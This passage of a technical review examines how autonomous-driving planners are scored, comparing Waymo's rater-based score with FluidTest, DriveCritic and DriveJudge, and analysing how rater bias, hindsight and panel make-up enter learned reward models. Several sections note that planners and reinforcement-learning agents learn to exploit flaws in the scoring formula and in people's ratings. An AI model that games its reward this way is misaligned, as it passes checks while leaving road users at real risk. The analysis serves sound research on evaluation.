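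3. AI models sort the threats into 32 types, which the researchers derived from California's driver handbook, and check the evidence for each. People decide the cases that the models can't settle.

The researchers used 151 of Waymo's 479 validation scenes. They left out scenes with an obviously uncertain future, scenes where the recorded car kept a constant velocity, and scenes where they couldn't draw the trajectories accurately.

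They tested Poutine, another end-to-end planner called RAP, and their own planner, VMA. The table gives the share of trajectories with each main type of threat:

| Threat | Poutine | VMA | RAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor driving quality | 33% | 28% | 29% |
| Collision | 17% | 16% | 9% |
| Failure to give priority | 10% | 7% | 12% |
| Any threat, including rarer types | 65% | 53% | 51% |

Poutine had the most threats of the three planners, although it had the lowest ADE. When the researchers sorted trajectories into ten bins by RFS, 40% of those in the highest bin still had a threat. If the bins are equal in size, each contains only about 15 trajectories per planner, so the 40% figure is rough.

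Many of these threats are not dangerous in the usual sense. About half of Poutine's total falls in the "poor driving quality" group, which includes inefficient driving, pointless lane changes and drifting sideways for no reason. Annotators had instructions to answer "yes" for an unnecessary manoeuvre as well as for a possible hazard.

The collision figures are more worrying. About one in six of Poutine's plans put the car on a collision course that the recorded drive avoided. This figure includes collisions that would happen after the plan's five seconds, and Waymo chose these scenes for their difficulty. But a planner that drives towards obstacles this often would need a lot of improvement.

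The headline percentages may exclude scenes that annotators were unsure about. Elsewhere, the researchers list 80 scenes with a threat for Poutine and 63 for RAP, or 53% and 42% of all 151 scenes. If about 28 uncertain scenes were excluded, the same counts would give 65% and 51%.

### How well annotators agree

Five people labelled Poutine's trajectories, including three of the project's researchers. The three researchers had an "overlap rate" of 79.31% and a Fleiss' kappa of 0.7145. Kappa measures how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce:

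κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. The two published figures are consistent if all three researchers gave the same answer in 79.31% of scenes. In the remaining scenes, only two agreed, so one of the three possible pairs matched. Average agreement between pairs is then 0.793 + 0.207/3 = 0.862. If 59% of the answers were "yes", two people answering at random at that rate would agree 0.59² + 0.41² = 0.516 of the time. This gives κ = (0.862 − 0.516) / (1 − 0.516) = 0.715.

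That is high agreement for such an open question, but the calculation excludes scenes marked "not sure", and including them would probably have lowered it. Training also improved agreement. Only one of the three researchers knew the full list of threats beforehand. The other two gave noisier answers at first, much like the two annotators from outside the project, and became more consistent after the team added examples to the instructions. The team did not have time to train the outside annotators this way.

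The outsiders were less consistent, partly because they found it hard to picture the car's motion from lines drawn on images. *Safety-Oriented Trajectory Ranking from BEV Perception Outputs* (2026), which compared a rule-based ranking with people's choices, also suggests that the way it displayed the scenes may have caused some disagreement. Annotators in FluidTest also disagreed about the road. Some accepted a plan that moved to the left because they thought the road was one-way, or wide and empty. Others overlooked a small drift towards traffic cones.

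The kappa therefore shows that people can learn to apply FluidTest's standard consistently, but not that the standard is right or that untrained drivers share it.

The researchers also argue that different planners should do badly on the same scenes if a test is reliable. Poutine added a threat in 73% of the scenes where RAP added one. The worst 10% of scenes for each planner by RFS overlapped by only 25%.

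This comparison is unfair to RFS because FluidTest's overlap would be higher by chance. Poutine added a threat in at least 53% of the scenes, so we would expect it to add one in at least 53% of RAP's problem scenes by chance, while two random sets of 10% would overlap by only about 10%. When the researchers took the worst half of the scenes by RFS, the overlap was 70%, compared with 50% expected by chance. On this evidence, RFS is about as consistent as FluidTest.

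### Why the two tests disagree

The findings from Waymo's replay and FluidTest can both be correct because the two tested different things. In the replay, the car drove the trajectories that raters had scored. FluidTest examined new plans, which RFS scores by their distance from the rated trajectories. Raters can therefore be good judges even if this formula misses dangers in new plans.

The two tests also set different standards. The 82% is how often RFS picks the best of several trajectories, even if that one is dangerous. FluidTest checks whether a plan adds any threat, regardless of the alternatives.

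But distance doesn't explain every disagreement. The researchers show three plans that scored 10 but that they consider dangerous. The distance formula is clearly at fault for one of them, the VMA plan that heads for the edge of the road. For the other two, the researchers also object to the rated trajectories, both of which raters gave 10 points. One of these trajectories fails to yield to a cyclist, although the recorded car did yield. The other creeps into a junction while the recorded car stays still.

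The difference may come from what each group could see. Waymo's raters could check each trajectory against what the other road users did next. FluidTest's annotators could play back only the previous second, and they had to consider what might happen. If a cyclist slowed down later in the recording, failing to yield could look harmless to a Waymo rater and reckless to a FluidTest annotator. A planner also has to decide without knowing what the cyclist will do, so the annotator's view is closer to its situation.

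FluidTest is also limited because it judges plans against the recorded drive, which can't fail because it can't add a threat to itself. The researchers describe their results as showing a large gap between AI planners and human driving, but the test didn't measure how often a human driver would add a threat. Waymo's recordings also include autonomous driving, so the "expert" is sometimes software. If the recorded car waited too long, a plan that sensibly moved off sooner could count as a threat.

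The researchers also told the annotators to report every plausible added threat, including possible future ones. The 65% therefore reflects human judgements under a cautious standard and is not an estimate of how often Poutine would crash.

FluidTest does not show that training on RFS made Poutine dangerous. It tested a rebuilt copy of the planner because Poutine's code was not public. The copy's score of 7.89 on Waymo's test matches Poutine's score before reinforcement learning. A more direct experiment would run FluidTest on the same planner before and after training on RFS. This would take little annotation time, since one annotator can label all 151 scenes in less than 20 minutes.

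RFS might be useful for comparing whole planners even if it is unreliable for single plans. VMA scored higher than the rebuilt Poutine on Waymo's test (8.06 versus 7.89) and added fewer threats, but two planners are too few to establish a pattern.

### Choosing between two trajectories

Rule-based scores need no raters, so they could conveniently replace human judgement if they agreed with it. *DriveCritic* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested whether EPDMS, an extended version of NAVSIM's score, does agree. One EPDMS rule penalises a car that stays more than half a metre from the centre of its lane for over two seconds, even if it is steering around a stopped vehicle.

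The researchers looked for scenes where recorded human drivers scored badly on lane keeping or progress. They paired each recorded trajectory with an alternative, and an annotator chose the better one. They also trained a vision-language model, DriveCritic, to make the same choices. The table gives agreement with the annotator on 1,166 test pairs:

| Method | Agreement |
|---|---|
| EPDMS | 41.4% |
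| GPT-5, without extra training | 55.2% |
| DriveCritic | 76.0% |
| Always choosing the recorded drive | 78.2% |

The last row, always choosing the recorded drive, is calculated from the published counts and is not one of the study's methods. The annotator preferred the recorded drive in 912 pairs. DriveCritic was not told which trajectory was recorded, so it couldn't simply use this rule, but its 76% is still less impressive when such a simple rule does better. DriveCritic also changed its choice in 18% of pairs when the researchers swapped the order of the two trajectories.

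EPDMS did worse than random guessing because the researchers had selected scenes where they expected it to fail. It would probably do better in ordinary traffic. The pairs are also of little use for studying danger, because the trajectories differed only in their scores for lane keeping and progress. They had perfect scores for everything else, including collisions.

The paper's main author labelled the whole test set alone, and Song and colleagues did not measure how well those labels agreed with anyone else's. No person individually judged any of the 4,564 training pairs. For the 2,626 pairs that involved a trade-off between lane keeping and progress, the researchers assumed that the recorded drive was better. GPT-5 picked the better option in the other 1,938 pairs, which differed only in progress.

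On the test pairs, the assumption matched the author's choice 92% of the time, and GPT-5, given instructions based on the author's guidelines, matched it 82% of the time. If the same rates hold for the training pairs, about one label in eight is wrong by the author's standard. GPT-5 also wrote the reasoning that DriveCritic learned to imitate in its first stage of training. DriveCritic's "human preferences" are therefore partly GPT-5's, checked against one person's choices.

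### Letting a model choose the rules

Sun, Xie and colleagues (2026) collected far more human labels for *DriveJudge*. Annotators watched 10,732 segments of recorded driving, most with low rule-based scores, and judged whether the driving was reasonable in context. The researchers cut the segments into 33,577 two-second windows, 15% of which showed unreasonable driving.

In the DriveJudge system, a vision-language model selects which of seven rules should apply to a scene, and formulas then calculate the score from those rules alone. For example, if a truck blocks the lane, the model can switch off the lane-keeping rule so that the car can steer around the truck without losing points.

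On 1,083 test windows, DriveJudge had an AUC of 0.789 for telling reasonable from unreasonable driving. EPDMS reached 0.577, and GPT-5.4, which scored the driving directly without extra training, reached 0.486, no better than guessing. Similarly, in FluidTest, a small version of ChatGPT found only 8% of the threats that annotators had labelled, while a model trained on such labels was 83% accurate on a small test. General-purpose models seem to need examples before they can apply the annotators' standard.

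This kind of training can also pass on the annotators' mistakes. If annotators approve a drive that breaks a rule, DriveJudge learns that the rule doesn't apply in that scene. That makes sense when the car breaks the rule to steer around a truck. But if they approve a near miss because nobody got hurt, the model learns to switch off the time-to-collision rule in similar scenes.

Sun and colleagues also tested DriveJudge on DriveCritic's pairs, after removing 304 that they considered ambiguous. DriveJudge agreed with the human label in 82.8% of the remaining 862 pairs, compared with 76.3% for DriveCritic. Sun and colleagues say that GPT-4 wrote the labels and humans verified them, whereas Song and colleagues say that one author labelled the test set. Song and colleagues are describing their own procedure and give more detail, so their account is more likely to be right.

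Removing ambiguous pairs may have biased the test towards faster driving. ADE always ranks the recorded drive first, because that drive is zero metres from itself. Its score of 70.53% on the remaining pairs means that the annotator preferred the recorded drive in 608 of them, down from 912 before the removal. The annotator had therefore preferred the recorded drive in all 304 removed pairs.

The original test contained exactly 304 pairs in which the trajectories differed only in progress and the annotator preferred the recorded, slower drive. If these are the pairs that Sun and colleagues removed, the annotator preferred the faster trajectory in every remaining pair that differs only in progress. The EPDMS results fit this explanation. EPDMS always favours the faster trajectory in such pairs, and it got about 483 pairs right before the removal and 487 afterwards, so it must have been wrong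 about nearly all of the removed pairs.

Sun and colleagues give an example of an ambiguous pair in which one car creeps forward and the other stays still, and they consider both safe. The FluidTest team counted creeping into a junction as a collision threat when the recorded car had waited.

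## How rater bias enters the learned objective

When two groups of annotators disagree about creeping into a junction, at least one group is wrong about the crash risk. Two groups that agree can also both be wrong, and a planner trained on their ratings will learn the mistake. To see which errors end up in the training labels, split a rating into four parts:

rating = target value + shared bias + personal offset + noise

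- The target value is what the rating should measure, such as the danger of a crash expressed on the rating scale.
- The shared bias is the error that raters have in common about a situation.
- The personal offset is how much higher or lower one rater scores everything.
- The noise is whatever would change if the same person rated the same clip on another day.

### What averaging removes

Suppose the target value is 5, the raters share a bias of −1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 2 points. Leaving personal offsets aside, the noise in the average of n ratings is 2/√n:

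| Raters | Noise left in the average | Size of shared bias | Typical total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 1 | 2.24 |
| 10 | 0.63 | 1 | 1.18 |
| 100 | 0.20 | 1 | 1.02 |
| 1,000 | 0.06 | 1 | 1.00 |

Ten raters cut the noise by more than two thirds, but however many people answer, the average settles at 4 instead of 5.

Some raters consistently score risk higher or lower than others. These personal offsets do little harm if the same ten people rate every scene, because they raise or lower all the labels together. If different people rate different scenes, an anxious panel can give an ordinary scene a higher risk rating than a calmer panel gives a dangerous one.

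A bias that all raters share doesn't change the ranking either, as long as it is the same in every situation. If raters score every trajectory one point too safe, the planner still makes the same choice, although a fixed limit on predicted risk would accept some trajectories that are too risky. The ranking becomes less accurate when raters misjudge only some situations.

High agreement between raters can't rule this out. The two halves of de Winter and colleagues' crowd agreed almost perfectly, but an error common to both halves would appear in both averages. *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026), which estimates how safe streets feel to pedestrians, notes that researchers rarely quantify the reliability of their human ratings, so readers can't compare accuracy figures across studies. For example, if the average of ten raters has a reliability of 0.67,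 as estimated earlier for the dashcam photographs, even a perfect model of the underlying ratings would correlate with that average at only √0.67, or about 0.82.

### Ratings compared with crash risk

*What's the Risk?* (Charlton, Starkey and colleagues, 2014) found errors that drivers seem to share. In a simulator in New Zealand, 69 people watched 28 minutes of video filmed from a car on rural roads and turned a thumbwheel to show how unsafe they felt. The researchers compared the average ratings at 77 locations with a risk score calculated from 13 road features, such as lane width and roadside hazards.

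The correlation between participants' ratings and calculated risk was only 0.08 across all 77 locations, but it was 0.77 when the 20 intersections were excluded. Some intersections had the highest calculated risk, but participants didn't rate them as especially dangerous. Participants also underrated ditches, narrow shoulders and poles close to the road, and overrated some bends and narrow lanes. In a second experiment, the researchers tracked ten people's eye movements. None of them looked at the ditch in the clip chosen for analysis.

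People gave nearly the same ratings when a stretch of road appeared twice. But the calculated score isn't a crash count, and the researchers filmed when there was little traffic, so an empty intersection may really have been safe at that moment. On the Japanese test track, by contrast, most of Kolekar and colleagues' drivers complained or took over at a junction.

Charlton and colleagues summarise a 1980 study in which Watts and Quimby had 60 drivers rate the risk along a 16-mile route. The ratings correlated at 0.37 with a measure of risk calculated from crash data and the drivers' speeds. The five places rated riskiest had no recorded crashes. Watts and Quimby suggested that drivers may have been careful there because the places looked dangerous.

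*Crash risk and subjective risk perception during urban cycling* (Von Stülpnagel, Petinaud and Lißner, 2022) describes cyclists' felt risk and crash risk as mostly well aligned. It also identifies places where cyclists seem to underestimate the danger, such as cycleways that run against the direction of car traffic.

Schepers, de Geus and colleagues (2020) found a clearer shared error. The vast majority of cyclists who end up in hospital crashed without a motor vehicle being involved, but most cyclists in the questionnaire study believed that collisions with motor vehicles cause most hospital admissions. Asking ten times as many cyclists would give a more precise estimate of what cyclists believe, but it would not correct the error.

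No published study seems to have compared people's ratings of an autonomous vehicle's planned trajectories with real crashes or near-crashes. Based on the road studies, raters are likely to share errors when they judge these trajectories, but those studies can't show how large the errors are.

### Why a planner finds underrated options

A planner that minimises predicted risk is more likely to choose a trajectory if raters have underrated its risk. Suppose a planner generates 64 candidate trajectories on a road with a blind bend. Four of them pull out into the oncoming lane and have a true risk of 6, but raters can't see the danger and score them 2. The other 60 have a true risk of 3, and raters score them correctly. If the planner's predictions match the ratings, it will choose one of the four more dangerous trajectories.

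A planner that minimises predicted risk pulls out every time, whereas one that chose at random would do so one time in 16. Yet the average error over all 64 candidates is only a quarter of a point, so the labels could easily look good on a test of average accuracy.

The same thing happens when the errors are small and scattered. Suppose all the candidates have a danger of 5, and the shared bias varies independently from one to the next with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1. The planner picks the candidate that looks safest:

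| Candidates | Average predicted risk of the chosen one | Actual danger |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 2 | 4.4 | 5 |
| 10 | 3.5 | 5 |
| 64 | 2.7 | 5 |

With 64 candidates, the chosen trajectory is on average 2.3 points more dangerous than its label indicates. If the labels also contain the 0.63 points of noise that remains with ten raters, the gap grows to 2.8 points. Adding raters can reduce the gap to 2.3 points but no lower.

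Real errors aren't independent, because raters tend to misjudge similar trajectories in similar ways, so the gap for 64 real candidates would probably be smaller. Reinforcement learning could widen it again, since the agent tries far more than 64 options during training. The agent can learn to exploit flaws in people's judgement, just as planners learned to exploit flaws in the RFS formula.

### Who answers the question

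A collision would affect a passenger, a cyclist beside the car and an employee at a screen differently. According to Tolksdorf and colleagues, the same moment can be riskier for one road user than for another because a collision may hurt one of them much more, and because one may be less able to predict what the other will do. For example, a car that overtakes through another driver's blind spot and cuts in may be in full control, while the other driver is surprised.

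Their planner can minimise the car's own risk, the risk to others, or the average of the two. At one simulated T-junction, the car turned left before another vehicle arrived when the planner minimised only the car's own risk, but stopped and let that vehicle pass when the planner minimised the average.

The car that considered only other road users performed worst overall. It was at significant risk itself, and it didn't consistently make others much safer than the car that used the average did. Across the T-junction scenarios, it even drove closer to other vehicles than the car that considered only itself, with an average distance to the nearest vehicle of 3.6 to 4.0 metres, compared with 4.1 metres. Replacing passengers' ratings with cyclists' ratings could therefore introduce a different bias.

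This study calculated risk instead of collecting ratings. The other vehicles couldn't react, and the researchers set by hand how uncertain other road users were about the car. But the cyclists in Valencia and the drivers in Sweden also responded to different dangers, so the choice of viewpoint probably matters for ratings too.

Trained employees, like Waymo's raters, are neither passengers in the car nor people in its path. Their training can make them more consistent, as it did for FluidTest's annotators. But if the instructions omit a danger, everyone who follows them will tend to miss it. Training then replaces measurable disagreement with a shared bias that researchers can't see in the ratings.

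### What raters can see

Waymo's raters can see what happened next, so hindsight bias may affect their scores. *The Propensity Effect* defines this bias as an inability to disregard a known outcome when estimating how likely it was beforehand.

Xiang, Zhang and Yan (2025), in *Exploring Micro Accidents and Driver Responses in Automated Driving*, showed people videos of automated cars making mistakes such as braking suddenly or weaving in their lane. Each of the 40 clips had two versions, one complete and one that stopped 0.4 seconds before the incident. Each participant watched one clip and rated the risk of the situation from 1 to 7. The average risk rating was 4.01 for the shortened clips and 4.61 for the complete ones (p = 0.006). Only 61 of the 189 people who saw a shortened clip expected an incident.

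Hindsight bias explains only part of the difference, because the incident is also new evidence about how well the car drives. A purer test of the bias would tell raters the outcome and ask them to base their judgment only on what a driver could have known beforehand.

Something went wrong in all of these clips, which raised their risk ratings. Most recordings of risky driving end without incident, so hindsight should make raters too lenient when they judge them. Suppose a car that overtakes before a blind bend meets oncoming traffic once in 1,000 times. Even if all 479 of Waymo's rated scenes showed this manoeuvre, there would be a 62% chance (0.999⁴⁷⁹) that none included an oncoming car.

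More recordings wouldn't solve the problem if raters judged only what happened. Under Waymo's standard deductions, a collision loses 2 points, so one collision in 1,000 recordings would lower the average score by 0.002 points. Waiting behind the van unnecessarily would lose a full point for hesitation. Raters have to deduct points for the danger itself, including in the 999 recordings where the road turned out to be clear.

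A poor display can also mislead many raters in the same way. *Safety-Oriented Trajectory Ranking from BEV Perception Outputs* describes a survey in which people compared pairs of trajectories on a simplified top-down map. All 21 participants rejected a collision with a car, and 20 of 21 rejected one with a pedestrian. But 7 of the 20 who answered the cyclist question chose the trajectory that hit the cyclist, even though the safe one was shorter. The researchers think the cyclist was hard to see.

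A Bradley-Terry reward model trained on these votes would assign a reward of ln(20/1), or 3.0, to avoiding the pedestrian and ln(13/7), or 0.6, to avoiding the cyclist. The planner would then treat hitting a cyclist as about a fifth as bad as hitting a pedestrian, because of a small symbol on a map. Adding participants would make these estimates more precise without correcting the error.

### What the question mixes together

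Xiang and colleagues also asked the people who saw shortened clips to rate the probability and severity of a possible incident separately. The overall risk ratings followed severity (a standardised coefficient of 0.77) much more closely than probability (0.30). Xiang and colleagues conclude that drivers focus on severity at the expense of probability. They may be right, but the coefficients alone don't prove it, because if severity varied more between the clips than probability did, even a perfect judge's ratings would follow severity more closely.

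If people neglect probability when they rate risk, a planner trained on their ratings could avoid frightening but very unlikely crashes and accept frequent minor ones. Engineers could ask raters about probability and severity separately and multiply the two, although people also estimate small probabilities poorly.

Waymo's score mixes safety with even more factors, since safety is only one of its five criteria. Separate safety labels, like those in PreSa, avoid this mixing, but they don't correct the error when raters misjudge safety.

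A rater's answer may also reflect things unrelated to driving. *Facial Emotion Recognition does not detect feeling unsafe in automated driving* lists social desirability, misunderstanding and cognitive dissonance among the biases of questionnaires. For example, someone who has just bought an automated car may not want to admit that it is frightening. Raters who answer afterwards can also neglect how long the danger lasted.

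### Two raters and 200 unavoidable collisions

*The Ethical Decision Head*, published in August 2026, presents an experiment in which human preferences led an agent to depart from a written rule. The researchers created 200 scenarios in which braking can't prevent a collision. The car can stay on course or swerve left or right. The software receives 40 numbers that describe the scene, including how many pedestrians are in each direction.

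A codebook lists the correct action under each of two ethical theories. The utilitarian rule minimises pedestrian casualties by swerving left in 100 scenarios, staying on course in 60 and swerving right in 40. The Kantian rule is always to stay on course, so the researchers used it only to check that the training worked, and the agent learned it reliably.

For the human preferences, two people from a college population compared pairs of trajectories and chose the more ethically appropriate one. Neither had studied these theories. Their choices trained a Bradley-Terry model, which supplied most of the agent's reward:

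reward = 0.3 · basic safety reward + 0.7 · learned reward

The researchers trained the agent on 160 scenarios and tested it on 40. After two million training steps, its choices matched the casualty-minimising rule in 17 of the 40 test scenarios (42.5%). When the researchers removed the human feedback and trained the agent on a hand-written reward alone, accuracy peaked at 90.3%.

They conclude that the raters rewarded self-sacrifice and inaction over actively redirecting harm, and that the agent learned this preference "faithfully". The details make this doubtful. With human feedback, the agent never swerved left in the 200 scenarios, although it did swerve right. A preference for inaction could explain why it stayed on course, but not why it swerved only to the right. One caption in the paper instead attributes the behavior to overfitting to noise in the preferences. The paper doesn't report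 how often the two raters chose self-sacrifice, which would be the most direct evidence.

The test is also very small. With 17 correct answers out of 40, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 29% to 58%. That range includes the scores expected from guessing randomly among three actions (33%) and from always swerving left (about 50%, if the test scenarios resemble the full set). The 90.3% isn't directly comparable, because no whole number of correct answers out of 40 gives that percentage, and it probably comes from the training curve. The gap is still large enough to suggest that the human feedback changed what the agent did, but the reason for the change is unclear.

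The researchers acknowledge that two raters can't establish what people in general prefer. Even if the public were evenly split on self-sacrifice, both raters in a randomly chosen pair would favour it one time in four.

The raters may also have had a different goal. Nobody had asked them to minimise casualties, so a low score against that rule doesn't mean they misjudged the danger.

### One reward for people who disagree

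When raters want different things, a single reward has to combine their answers, and the make-up of the panel can decide what the car does. Suppose passengers and cyclists rate the risk of two manoeuvres from 0 to 10. The car can pass a cyclist closely, or wait behind the cyclist with a lorry close behind the car:

| | Passengers | Cyclists | Average of 80 passengers and 20 cyclists | Average of 50 and 50 |
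|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close pass | 2 | 7 | **3.0** | 4.5 |
| Wait | 4 | 3 | 3.8 | **3.5** |

If 80 passengers and 20 cyclists rate a close pass, their average risk rating is 3.0 and the car makes the pass. If 50 of each rate it, the average is higher and the car waits, although no individual rating has changed. The 3.0 average also makes the pass look mildly risky, even though one rater in five considers it very dangerous.

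Pairwise choices also hide the disagreement. If the 80 passengers choose the close pass and the 20 cyclists choose to wait, a Bradley-Terry model gives the close pass the same score advantage over waiting as it would if all 100 people were unsure and each chose the close pass 80% of the time.

In *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons*, Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025) make the weights explicit. A simulated car is behind a cyclist doing 5 km/h on a road where overtaking is illegal. Each of four trajectories gets a score for how well it suits a policymaker, who wants the car to stay in its lane, a driver, who wants to save time, and a cyclist, who wants space and doesn't want a car following for long:

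total = B · (w₁ · policymaker + w₂ · driver + w₃ · cyclist)

The weights add up to 1. With equal weights, overtaking with a small gap ranks first and staying behind the cyclist ranks last. More weight on the cyclist favours a wide overtake, and more weight on the policymaker favours staying behind. Near the boundaries, a small change in the weights changes which manoeuvre ranks first.

The factor B is meant to stop designers from ignoring anyone. It is 1 when the weights are equal and 0 when any weight is zero. But B is the same for all four trajectories, so once a designer has fixed the weights, B can't change which one is chosen unless B is zero.

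The cyclist's score also averages over the whole trajectory, so a brief close pass may lower it only slightly. The cyclists in Valencia, who rated each pass separately, might well rank the options differently. Suryana and colleagues wrote the three formulas themselves and didn't ask anyone to rate the trajectories. Their simulation shows how much the weights matter, but not what the weights should be.

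### When feeling safe is the goal

Much of this is arguably not bias, because if a company wants its passengers to feel safe, their ratings define the target. A passenger who is terrified by a lorry with a tiny chance of hitting the car may be reporting that fear accurately. The fear is a shared bias relative to crash risk, but it belongs in the target value for comfort. The mistake comes later, when someone uses the same ratings to measure crash risk.

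*Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* argues that pedestrians' perceived safety is worth measuring for its own sake, because people avoid streets, change how they travel or stay at home based on how a place feels. Crash records can't replace measurements of perceived safety, just as crime records can't show which streets people are afraid to use.

This defence works only when the raters are the people whose feelings are the target. A passenger's rating defines the passenger's comfort but is not a reliable measure of the cyclist's. An employee who knows how the recording ends is guessing how a passenger would have felt, and that guess can be biased. Noise and small panels are problems whatever the target is.

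Nor does comfort replace safety, so the planner would still need a separate limit on crash risk.

### What the remedies leave unsolved

**Modelling raters separately.** A network can take the rater's identity or group as an extra input and predict individual ratings instead of their average. This can correct for raters who consistently score high or low, and keep passengers' views separate from cyclists'. Yang and colleagues used a partial version of this approach, training separate networks for groups of similar drivers.

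Modeling each rater separately requires many ratings from each person. If ten people had supplied all of Waymo's public scores, they would have averaged only about 144 each. Separate models make the choice between raters visible, which is an improvement, but someone still has to decide whose predicted rating the planner follows. Errors that all raters share will also appear in every model.

A network could also predict the whole distribution of ratings. In the example with 80 passengers and 20 cyclists, the 90th percentile rating is 7 for the close pass and 4 for waiting. A planner that minimises this percentile would wait, even though the close pass has the lower average rating.

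Choosing the 90th percentile instead of the 70th is again a decision to give more weight to the raters who perceive the most risk. A wide spread can also come from careless answers rather than real disagreement, and repeated ratings by the same people would help to separate the two. The worst case is a danger that nobody notices, because everyone rates it low and the narrow distribution makes the network's prediction look certain.

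Recruiting more widely helps when the bias comes from who was asked. Schepers and colleagues found that cyclists' mistaken belief about hospital admissions was more common in regions where fewer people cycle, so a panel from one such region would be more prone to that mistake than a mixed panel. But wider recruitment can't correct an error that nearly everyone makes. It also does little to add a cyclist's perspective if the new raters all watch the scene from the driver's seat, because a cyclist's judgement of a close pass may depend on seeing it from the bicycle.

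Hiding the recorded future from raters would remove the most obvious source of hindsight bias, but choosing where to stop the clip is difficult. *The Propensity Effect* reports that hindsight bias reversed when people watched animations of traffic accidents and judged the likelihood of a crash shortly before it happened. A clip that stops too late could therefore make a crash seem almost inevitable. Roese and Vohs (2012) report that considering alternative explanations for a known outcome can reduce hindsight bias, so Waymo could ask raters who already know the outcome what would have happened if the cyclist hadn't slowed down.

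Calibrating ratings against outcomes is the only remedy that directly tests for errors all raters share. Researchers would group situations by type, compare each type's average rating with how often it leads to harm, and correct the ratings for types that raters misjudge. Charlton and colleagues' results suggest that correcting the ratings for intersections alone could make a large difference.

Crashes are too rare for most of this calibration, so near-crashes are the obvious substitute. *Re-evaluating the Use of Near-Crashes as Surrogates for Crashes* supports using them to model moderate and severe events, but leaves extreme crashes to future work. Human judgement can also enter the calibration data. *Development of a Naturalistic Observer-Based Rating of Near-Crash Severity* presents a procedure in which trained observers use video and motion data to rate a near-crash's severity. If these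 observers and the original raters overlook the same danger, comparing their ratings won't reveal it.

A formula can reduce this dependence on people. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Which Trajectory Is Safer?*, point out that a yes-or-no collision label treats a drive with a wide margin and one that misses by a fraction of a second as equally safe. Their score, FutureRisk, instead measures how closely and for how long a drive approached an unsafe state. It starts from the time a driver would need to react and brake:

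safety time = reaction time + closing speed / available deceleration + allowance for uncertainty

The safety time is 3.5 seconds for a reaction time of 1 second, a closing speed of 10 m/s, a deceleration of 5 m/s² and an allowance of 0.5 seconds. A network adjusts this value to the situation, but its median estimate must stay between half and twice the formula's value. Luo and colleagues report that FutureRisk agrees better with collision labels than existing measures do.

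Researchers could compare ratings with such a score without waiting for crashes. But FutureRisk uses the recorded movements of road users, so, like a rater who knows what happened next, it can miss dangers that came to nothing. If a car pulls out before a blind bend and nobody is coming, there is no oncoming vehicle to raise the score. The training data for near misses also depend on someone braking or swerving hard, so a near miss that nobody notices may not count.

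Crash records can also make a dangerous place look safe. If Watts and Quimby are right, the frightening places on their route had no crashes because people drove carefully there. If a planner learned from those records that the places were safe and sped up, it would no longer be taking the care that had prevented crashes.
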